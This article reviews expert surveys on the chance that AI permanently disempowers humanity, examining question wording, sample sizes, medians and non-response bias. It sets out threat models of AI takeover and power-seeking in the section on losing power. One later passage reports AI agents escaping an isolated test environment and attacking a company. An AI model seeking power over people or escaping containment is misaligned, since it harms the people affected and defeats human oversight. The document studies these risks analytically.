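# What Expert Surveys Say About the Chance That AI Permanently Disempowers Humanity

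## What is being asked, and of whom

Since 2008, researchers have used surveys, forecasting tournaments and expert panels to ask informed people how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts sends to people who have published at leading AI venues. Its four rounds drew 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Other researchers have put related questions to specialists in AI risk, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. The answers range from far below 1% to near certainty, partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they answered different questions.

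### Credences and how researchers summarise them

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, and it measures how strongly they believe it. Someone with a credence of 10% considers the claim about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from a bag of ten. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest ESPAI round, cautions that the survey's figures are expert estimates of an unprecedented risk, not probabilities calculated from measured frequencies.

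If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total divided by the number of people. Here it is 20%, mostly because of the 82% answer. A percentile marks a position in the ranked answers. A quarter of the answers lie at or below the 25th percentile, and the median is the 50th. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles shows how widely the middle half of the answers is spread.

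Researchers also report the share of people whose estimate meets some threshold, such as 10%. This share is easy to mistake for a probability. If a third of a group puts the chance of disaster at 10% or more, that doesn't mean the group sees a one-in-three chance of disaster.

### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Extinction, the clearest of the outcomes that surveys cover, means that no humans remain. Permanent disempowerment of living humans means that people survive, perhaps in comfort, but humanity permanently loses the ability to steer its own future. Existential catastrophe is a broader category. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), quotes Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes extinction and any other event that would "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent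 life for desirable development.

These outcomes overlap but are not the same. A dictator who used AI to rule the world badly forever would plausibly cause an existential catastrophe, even with everyone alive and a human in charge. If AI systems instead ran the world permanently and well, humanity would be disempowered, but whether its potential had been destroyed would depend on what one values. Bales mostly sets aside the question of whether disempowerment is always bad.

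The best-known survey wording combines two of the three. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents have to decide for themselves how bad a loss of control must be to count as similar to extinction. In another ESPAI question, respondents divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The same five categories appear in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round. The "e.g." allows respondents to include anything they consider about as terrible as extinction. Grace and colleagues suggest that most people had extinction or severe disempowerment in mind, because answers to the two questions were close. That is a reasonable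 guess, but people picturing different outcomes could also give similar numbers.

Other surveys ask about different outcomes. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, reported on a survey that asked researchers about a disaster on the scale of nuclear war. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a much lower threshold. It is a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously, see their peers' reasoning and then revise their ratings. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study defined "catastrophe" as more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale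 damage to democracy or privacy. A million deaths is roughly one person in eight thousand, a loss humanity could suffer while remaining fully in charge of its future.

Public statements blur the outcomes in the same way. Chivers (2026), headlined *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Those words could also describe a future in which billions of people are still alive.

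### What it would mean to lose power

Bales starts from two notions of power. One party has *power over* another when it can get the other to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. This needn't be harmful, as when a basketball coach has power over a team that consents to the training and gains from it. When the power is illegitimate, Bales calls the result domination. *Power to* is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, above all to build a flourishing life. He calls the loss of this capacity incapacitation. He adds a loss at the level of the species, disenfranchisement, in which humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

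ESPAI's "disempowerment of the human species" seems closest to disenfranchisement, though the word "severe" suggests some incapacitation too. Bales describes a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society on them, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Humans would live well but have no say in the broad course of events, and Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this is disempowerment. Two respondents who both expected this future could give ESPAI answers near 0% and near 100% without either misreading the question.

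He also separates the routes by which humanity might lose power:

- In an AI takeover, AI systems themselves actively seize power.
- In a human seizure of power, a group of people uses AI to disempower everybody else.
- In a gradual loss of influence, nobody seizes anything. AI spreads into more and more settings until the world is too complex for people to understand or meaningfully shape.

Definitions that treat humanity as a species don't fit well when one person uses AI to seize power. Bales's definition of disenfranchisement excludes even the "dictatorial whims of a single human", so a world under one person's AI-backed tyranny would not count, though most people living in it would surely call themselves disempowered.

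Bales writes about takeover, and his main point is that AI gaining power and humans losing it are separate claims. The usual argument that AI will gain power is that some AI systems will pursue goals, and that money, resources and influence help with almost any goal. This argument is about "power to". It needs more steps to show that humans would be disempowered, because one party's gain in "power to" can leave others better off. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and the patients gain health.

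One argument is that AI systems would seek power over people, to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales notes that this works best for systems of middling ability, in a "Goldilocks zone". Weaker systems couldn't dominate anyone, and much stronger ones would have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human resistance. The argument also works best if systems would gain more by force than by trade, which is far from obvious when war is destructive and people could ally themselves with rival systems. Another argument is that a system with very large-scale goals that could never be fully satisfied might take the resources humans need to live, without any interest in controlling them. Bales thinks this conclusion follows fairly well from the premises, but he regards the existing arguments for the strongest premises as speculative.

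A survey respondent can be nearly certain that AI will become enormously powerful and still think it unlikely that AI will permanently disempower humanity.

### Time limits, conditions and causes

Some questions set a time limit. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, which breaks the risk into steps, covers the period up to 2070. The questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament ran to the end of the century. One version of the ESPAI question includes the phrase "within the next 100 years", and the others have no time limit.

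The probability someone gives can depend heavily on the question's time limit. Someone who thinks the danger is a constant 0.1% a year, starting in 2026, should give a probability of about 0.4% by 2030, 4% by 2070, 7% by 2100 and 9.5% within 100 years. With no time limit, the probability approaches 100%, because even a small yearly risk adds up over enough years. Hardly anyone believes the danger is constant, but the example shows that the answer to a question without a date depends partly on whether the danger ever ends.

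Reports of a forecast can also change its deadline. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, speaks of "the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who works there on keeping AI in line with human values, gives a figure for "the next decade". The bullet points above the article apply Hubinger's figure to this decade, moving his deadline from about 2036 to about 2030.

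Then there are conditions. ESPAI's question about good and bad impacts tells respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. Grace and colleagues define HLMI as the stage at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An answer given under that assumption is a conditional credence. To turn it into an unconditional one, a person has to weigh it by how likely they think the condition is. Write D for disempowerment this century and H for the arrival of HLMI this century:

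P(D) = P(D given H) × P(H) + P(D given no H) × P(no H)

If someone gives H a 50% chance, and gives D a 10% chance if H happens and no chance otherwise, their unconditional probability of D is 5%. A newspaper could report either 10% or 5% as their estimate.

Survey questions also differ in the cause they name. The general ESPAI question covers all "future AI advances", so it includes AI takeover, human tyranny and a war fought with AI-designed weapons. A narrower version covers only "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Every disaster that fits the narrower version also fits the general one, so a consistent person can't give the narrower version a higher probability. The same holds for the version with the 100-year limit. AI Impacts gave each respondent only one of the three questions, so nobody had to reconcile their answers, but large random groups should still give the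 general question the highest probability, or close to it.

Some respondents find even these versions too vague. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in ESPAI and came to regret it, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey doesn't specify how or when extinction would happen, or what the AI could do. He is largely right about the general question. The other versions each add only one of these details, either a cause, a date or a defined level of ability.

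The answer format matters too. ESPAI asks people to type in a probability. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll in which 103 researchers chose how *plausible* it was that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. An answer such as "somewhat plausible" can't be converted into a percentage. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a Harvard audience that answered an adapted ESPAI question, which added a remark about "unimpeded" development and offered ranges instead of asking for a number. The audience was also self-selected and answered more than two years after the ESPAI respondents, so one can't tell how much any single difference affected the result.

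### The main designs side by side

| Study and question | Outcome | Time limit | Condition or cause | Population | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*) | "Extremely bad" long-run impact, e.g. extinction | None | Given HLMI | Conference authors | 352 in the whole survey |
| ESPAI 2022 and 2023, impact question (Grace and colleagues) | As above | None | Given HLMI | Conference authors | 559 and 2,704 |
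| ESPAI 2022 and 2023, general question (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Any future AI advances | Conference authors | 149 and 1,321 |
| ESPAI 2022 and 2023, control question (Grace and colleagues) | As above | None | Human inability to control AI | Conference authors | 162 and 661 |
| ESPAI 2023, dated question (Grace and colleagues) | As above | 100 years | Any future AI advances | Conference authors | 655 |
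| ESPAI 2024, general question (Portfolio) | As above | None | Any future AI advances | Conference authors | 1,489 across three versions |
| Delphi study (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | Over a million deaths, over US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage | By 2030 | Each of 24 kinds of AI risk | Specialists in AI risk | 272 |

Very few of these questions come close to measuring the chance of permanent disempowerment this century. ESPAI's dated question is the closest, but only 655 people answered it. Its outcome includes extinction, its time frame ends a couple of decades after 2100, and the word "severe" excludes milder losses of control. None of the survey designs isolates the case in which people survive without power. A combined probability for extinction or disempowerment gives only an upper limit for that case. Estimating its probability would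 require asking the same people about extinction alone and subtracting that figure from the combined one.

The surveys differ as much in whom they ask as in how they word their questions. ESPAI surveys people who have published at AI conferences, whether or not they have read about AI catastrophe. Of the Delphi study's 272 experts, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, 231 had produced three or more substantive works, and only nine were at a frontier AI company. Portfolio notes that ESPAI probably under-represents such companies too, because they now publish less at the venues it samples. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* put the same questions to experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people selected for accurate forecasts on short-range questions.

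Better-matched questions would remove some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. They concluded that differing definitions explain part of the spread, but people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. The review is only indirect evidence here because it is mainly about timing. Language models also did the primary drafting, which human researchers checked and revised.

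Each kind of study is useful for something different. Surveys of conference authors can show what a broad technical community believes and, if the wording stays the same from year to year, whether its views change. Polls that ask about agreement or concern measure how common a worry is, but reveal little about how likely respondents think the outcome is. Surveys and public statements of risk specialists show the views of people who have spent years on the arguments, though many of them entered the field because they were already worried. Tournaments and standing panels let researchers compare groups on identical questions and check their short-range forecasts against events. A tournament can also test whether debate changes anyone's mind. Estimates built up from the steps of an argument come from far fewer people, but they show which step people disagree about.

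## Surveys of AI conference authors, 2016 to 2024

Before the ESPAI series began, the Oxford philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire about the long-run effects of AI to several groups in 2012 and 2013, including the 100 most-cited people in the field. Their paper first came out in 2016, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) is a later online copy. On average, respondents saw about a one-in-three chance that advanced machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. That is higher than most of the figures below, but it covers every outcome that is bad on balance, including many that would leave people alive and in charge.

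Müller and Bostrom told recipients that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so anyone who read the invitation could guess what interested him before deciding whether to reply. The two also urged people to answer even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided", because the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody took part.

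In 2019 another team, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, surveyed people who had presented at ICML and NeurIPS, two of the main machine-learning conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports forecasts from 296 researchers. Those contacted for the first time collectively gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arriving by 2060. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent gave 20% to an "extremely good" long-run impact and 2% to an "extremely bad" one. ESPAI's median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. These figures don't show that worry dipped in 2019, because Zhang and colleagues had reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions against direct comparison for that reason.

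### How AI Impacts finds and invites respondents

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The 2022 invitations went to a random half of the previous year's authors, because the team was sharing its list of email addresses with another survey. In 2023 it added three conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Authors from the four added venues answered much as the others did, so adding those venues probably doesn't explain the differences between the 2022 and 2023 results.

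The emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to give people who were especially worried about AI, or especially dismissive of the worry, as little reason as possible to opt in or out because of their opinions. Recipients could still find out more about the survey, since the emails also linked to earlier rounds and named some of the researchers and their institutions. By 2023 many recipients had probably also seen press coverage of it.

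In 2023 AI Impacts tested how payment affected the response rate to its survey. It offered one pilot group, 5% of the list, $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and offered a second group of the same size nothing. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid pilot group. It estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes. Recipients also got an advance notice and at least four reminders. Of those contacted, 15% took part.

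The 2024 round used the same six venues. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published there in 2023, and 2,052 (about 10%) replied. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gives most questions to a random subset of respondents. In 2023 every respondent got the question about the long-run impact of HLMI, then one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment. About half received the general version, and the rest were split almost evenly between a version about losing control of AI and a version with a 100-year limit. Because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the three groups should hold similar views on average, and any difference in their answers beyond sampling error comes from differences between the questions.

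### What the four questions say

For the impact question, respondents suppose that HLMI arrives and estimate "how positive or negative" its effect on humanity will be "in the long run". They divide 100% among five categories: extremely good (for example, "rapid growth in human flourishing"), good on balance, roughly neutral, bad on balance, and extremely bad.

The other three questions ask for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In the general question, the cause is "future AI advances", and in the control question, it is human inability to control advanced AI. The dated question is the general one with a 100-year limit.

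The series' main strength is that AI Impacts has kept this wording nearly constant. A change in the answers between rounds can't come from a rewritten question, as it could in the comparison with Zhang and colleagues.

### Results by question and round

| Question | Round | Sample | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact question, "extremely bad" | 2016 | 352 in the whole survey | 5% | – | – |
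| Impact question, "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Impact question, "extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General question | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| General question | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| General question | 2024 | Part of the 1,489 below | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| Control question | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | – |
| Control question | 2023 | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
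| Dated question | 2023 | 655 | 5% | – | 41% |
| General, control and dated questions together | 2024 | 1,489 | – | 18.2% | 51% |

The 2016 median comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and most of the 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues. The 16.2% mean comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The 2024 figures come from press reports on AI Impacts' paper, mainly Portfolio's. Smartmania's shorter article, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same mean and median. Portfolio also reports that 26% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 25%.

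The median estimate was 5% or 10% in every round and for every version of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* treats the agreement in 2023 as evidence that the finding is robust, since each person who finished the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction and the four wordings produced similar medians. This answers the complaint that the finding depends on one oddly phrased question, but it isn't evidence about whether the people who replied resemble those who didn't, because all four results come from the same pool of volunteers.

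The gap between the questions is larger in the means than in the medians. In 2023 the mean answer was 9% for "extremely bad" on the impact question and 16.2% on the general question. If anything, one would expect the impact question to have the higher mean, because respondents had to assume that HLMI arrives, and "extremely bad" can include disasters other than extinction and disempowerment. The answer format may be part of the reason, since people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes have less left for the worst one. It is also odd that the control question had the highest median, since it specifies the narrowest cause.

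Both means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. At the other end, a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 round answered 1% or less, according to the commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

Worry also didn't rise steadily across the surveys. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, although OpenAI launched ChatGPT and large numbers of people signed two open letters about AI's dangers during that period. The mean for "extremely good" also fell, so respondents had moved slightly away from both extremes.

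### Hope and fear in the same people

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 59% of net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Of all respondents, 64% put some probability on both extremes.

AI Impacts sums this up by saying that the survey has few confident optimists or pessimists. That seems right, and it makes it hard to divide AI researchers into worried and unworried camps. News reports that "most AI researchers expect good outcomes" and that "most AI researchers see a real chance of extinction" could both accurately describe the 2023 round, in which 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome.

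The median probability respondents gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% throughout.

### Who gives higher and lower answers

Grace and colleagues compared several groups within the 2023 sample and found mostly small differences. On the extinction questions, respondents in universities and in industry both gave a median answer of 5%. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in Europe or North America.

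Seniority made little difference. About 58% of all participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, as did 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people with 20 or more years in their current field.

The effect of having thought about the subject is less clear, because Grace and colleagues' figures conflict. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject and 5% among those who had thought about it little. On the impact question, one table shows that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of more than 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. A second table shows a median of 5% in both groups for the same outcome. The tables can't both be right, because if 71% of a group answers above 10%, its median must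 also be above 10%. The survey's overall results fit the second table better, so the 71% figure looks like a mistake, and the difference between 9% and 5% is more reliable evidence.

Even that smaller difference has two possible explanations. Thinking about a question should improve people's answers, but people may also think about AI catastrophe because it already frightens them. Grace and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and don't choose between them. Their survey can't distinguish the two because it recorded how much people had thought about the subject but not what they believed beforehand.

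### Views on how a catastrophe might come about

ESPAI also includes questions about some of the ideas behind the usual arguments for AI risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a highly capable system will give people exactly what they ask for, which may be very different from what they want. AI Impacts showed respondents a summary of this argument. In 2023, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% considered it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

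Respondents also estimated the chance that an argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct. The argument is that AI systems would take over most research and speed up progress, including progress in AI itself, and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, half of respondents put the chance at 40% or less. In 2022 and 2023, the median answer was "about even chance".

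In 2023 AI Impacts also listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each one in 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance". Power-seeking is central to the best-known argument for an AI takeover. The typical respondent seems to take Russell's problem seriously but doubt that AI systems will try to gain power. A 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe is about what one might expect from someone with those views, though nobody asked respondents how they arrived at their numbers.

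Respondents may also have had other routes to disaster in mind. AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% said so of dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and growing inequality. Only 46% and 43% said so of the two scenarios about powerful AI systems with badly set goals.

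Those last figures look low compared with the 51% who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. The time limits may explain some of the gap, because two of the three extinction questions have no deadline and the third allows a century. Respondents could also be thinking of engineered plagues or permanent tyranny, which fit the wording of the general question even if no AI system pursues goals of its own.

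### Safety research and the pace of development

Growing support for safety research is one of the clearest trends in the series. AI Impacts defines such research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. It then rose slightly to 70% in 2023, and Portfolio puts the 2024 figure at 72%.

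This is weak evidence that respondents feared extinction, because the definition is so broad. The examples given to respondents included work on long-term existential risks, but also making machine-learning systems easier to interpret and policy research on spreading AI's benefits. A person could support all of this and still think the chance of extinction is negligible. In 2023 AI Impacts added research on bias to the list for half of the respondents, and their answers hardly changed.

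There is no majority view on how fast AI should progress. AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. In 2024, 34% preferred slower progress, 29% the current speed and 34% faster progress. The share preferring "much slower" progress grew from 5% to 9%.

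In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, or work on the most advanced systems (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Support for slowing down may have grown since 2024, but this result isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's question about AI progress as a whole. Someone could want frontier companies to slow down and still welcome faster progress in medical imaging.

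### The rise from 5% to 10%

Between October 2023 and December 2024, the median answer to the general question doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, from 16.2% to 18.3%. AI researchers' worry therefore seems to have grown much less than the median did.

This is because few respondents choose answers between 5% and 10%. In 2023 the median was 5%, so at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less. Another 47% answered 10% or more, so at most about 3% chose anything in between. With answers distributed this way, the median stays at 5% until roughly half of the respondents answer 10% or more, and then it jumps instead of rising gradually to 6% or 7%.

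The share giving at least 10% is a better measure of the change than the median. Combining the three 2023 versions in proportion to their sample sizes gives about 46.5%, against 51% in 2024. The median therefore doubled while this share rose by only four or five percentage points. A gap of this size would be unusual if both rounds were random samples from a population whose views hadn't changed. There was probably a real but modest increase among the people who replied.

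Higher figures don't necessarily mean that individual researchers became more worried. AI Impacts draws a fresh list of authors for each round, so new entrants to a fast-growing field could raise the figures without anybody changing their mind. The share of recipients who replied also fell, from 15% to 10%, and those who replied may have been more concerned than those who didn't. Following the same people over time would show whether their views changed. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019, when they resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey.

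Shorter timelines don't explain the rise very well either. The year by which respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023, and then to 2042 in 2024. The first shift was much larger, yet the median on the general question stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, and answers to the impact question became less pessimistic. The forecast dates are also not very reliable. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about the automation of every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the 50% date was 2098.

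The impact question would be a useful check because it ran in all the earlier rounds and its 2023 sample was twice the size of the general question's. If the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" also rose in 2024, that would strengthen the case that opinion really changed. But Portfolio's account of the 2024 round covers only the questions about extinction and disempowerment.

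### Answers from December 2024

AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them. They appeared during a public argument about AI risk, but respondents had answered too early to be reacting to it or to the events of that July and September. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. An investigation found that about 700 agents took part, according to Smartmania. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and a few days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

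We can't infer from the 2024 answers what the same researchers would say now. The incidents may have made many of them more pessimistic. Two more years of rapid progress without a catastrophe may have somewhat reassured others, much as the average answer to the impact question fell after ChatGPT came out.

Some of the surveys' technical forecasts also look too slow now. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics without human help within 27 years, according to the first version of Grace and colleagues' paper. By September 2026, people were using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades, the Los Angeles Times reported. The newspaper didn't report how much help the systems had, so this may fall short of what the survey described, but it is far closer than respondents expected after three years.

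## How non-response and question wording affect the author surveys

Of the people AI Impacts invited to its surveys, 17% took part in 2022, 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. If the people who reply worry more than those who don't, the results overstate how worried the field is. People might also give different numbers if the questions were worded differently. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers most of these objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, though some of her answers are better than others.

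### The range that a 10% response leaves open

Suppose AI Impacts invites 1,000 researchers, 100 reply, and 51 of those give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, which matches the proportions in 2024. The share of all 1,000 who would answer that way could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the other 900 would, to about 95%, if all of them would. The higher response rate in 2023 hardly narrows this range. That year, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the general question, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7% to 92%. Inviting more people at the same response rate doesn't help, since 2,000 replies from 20,000 people leave the same range as 100 from 1,000.

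Neither end of the range is believable. To get down to 5%, every worried researcher on the list would have to reply, against about one in twenty of the rest. Milder imbalances are more realistic, and their effect is easy to work out. If people above some threshold are k times as likely to reply as people below it, and s is the share of replies above the threshold, then the share among everyone invited is

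s / (s + k(1 − s))

| How many times as likely worried people are to reply (k) | Share giving at least 10% to extinction or disempowerment, 2024 | Share giving at least 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (they reply less) | 61% | 67% |
| 1 (no imbalance, as published) | 51% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 41% | 48% |
| 2 | 34% | 41% |
| 3 | 26% | 31% |

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, made a similar calculation. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as unworried ones, a published 40% would fall to about 20%, but the commenter thought an effect that large implausible. The largest measured gaps in reply rates, such as the one between academia and industry, were around 1.5 to 1. A gap of that size in either direction would put the real figure between 30% and 50%. That range seems a sensible starting point,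 but the measured gaps concern jobs and seniority, and nobody has measured the gap between worried and unworried researchers.

The medians are more sensitive to non-response than the shares. An imbalance of 1.4 would push the 2023 median for "extremely bad" below 5%. In 2024, 51% of answers to the three questions combined were at or above 10%, so an imbalance of just 1.05 would push the combined median below 10%. No survey of this kind could detect such a small imbalance. It is safer to say that a substantial minority of AI researchers, perhaps a third or more, see at least a one-in-ten chance of something like extinction than to say that the typical researcher does.

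Another commenter in the same thread argued that a 15% response rate is too low to learn from, and pointed out that the medical journal *JAMA* asks for more than 60% and the *BMJ* more than 65%. Grace replies in the *FAQ* that the median across 199 surveys in one analysis was 26%, that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people tend to get about 10%, and that a similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. So ESPAI's response rate is ordinary, but a survey with an ordinary rate can still have a large bias. The bias equals the share of people who didn't reply multiplied by the difference between their views and those of the people who did, and the response rate doesn't measure that difference.

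### Who stays away

AI Impacts' main protection against non-response bias is its vague invitation, but people could still open the survey, read the questions and leave. Grace and colleagues report that 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey answered nothing. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and then declined.

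At most, leaving out people like him raised the share giving an "extremely bad" outcome at least 5% from 49% to 58%, and the share giving it at least 10% from 32% to 38%. Those figures assume that all 492 would have given it less than 5%. The real effect must be smaller, because some of the 492 surely just ran out of time. Extinction also doesn't come up until the third page, and many of them had probably quit by then.

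This calculation leaves out people who recognised the survey and never opened it. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under various logos and affiliations, including those of Oxford and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. Response rates before reminders were 8% to 9% for every combination of logos. She says this wasn't a careful experiment. It also tracked only how many people replied, so a logo that attracted worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics would leave the rate unchanged.

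In 2023, 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. This rules out the idea that many unconcerned respondents quit partway through. Grace also argues that if many people were avoiding the survey because of its extinction questions, more would have quit on reaching them. That argument is weaker, because people who have already started get $50 for finishing and can't skip the impact question.

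The reply also does not cover the 2022 survey, which only 73% of participants finished. In the published results, 48% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. If everyone who dropped out that year would have given it less than 10%, that share would fall to about 35%, slightly below the 2023 figure. Part of the apparent decline in worry between the two rounds could therefore come from who dropped out in 2022.

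Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who didn't. The share of respondents who worked in industry was 61% of the share among non-respondents, and for women the figure was 66%. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the base rate. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her own invitation, had already said in Scientific American that she suspected the survey would attract junior people with less email to answer.

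These differences would distort the results only if the underrepresented groups also held different views, and mostly they don't. Industry and academic respondents had the same median on the extinction questions, and seniority made little difference. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. People who studied in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would slightly raise the estimates of these risks. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison can only reveal biases related to facts on a researcher's web page, which usually doesn't include their opinion of AI risk.

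Grace's best evidence on non-response bias comes from respondents who had at most discussed the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a few times. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents, and they probably didn't spend fifteen minutes on a survey out of fear of AI. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought about the subject "a great deal", and this group should include nearly all the committed safety researchers. Even if everyone in it gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least 5%, removing the group would leave 53% of the rest at or above 5%, so the median wouldn't change.

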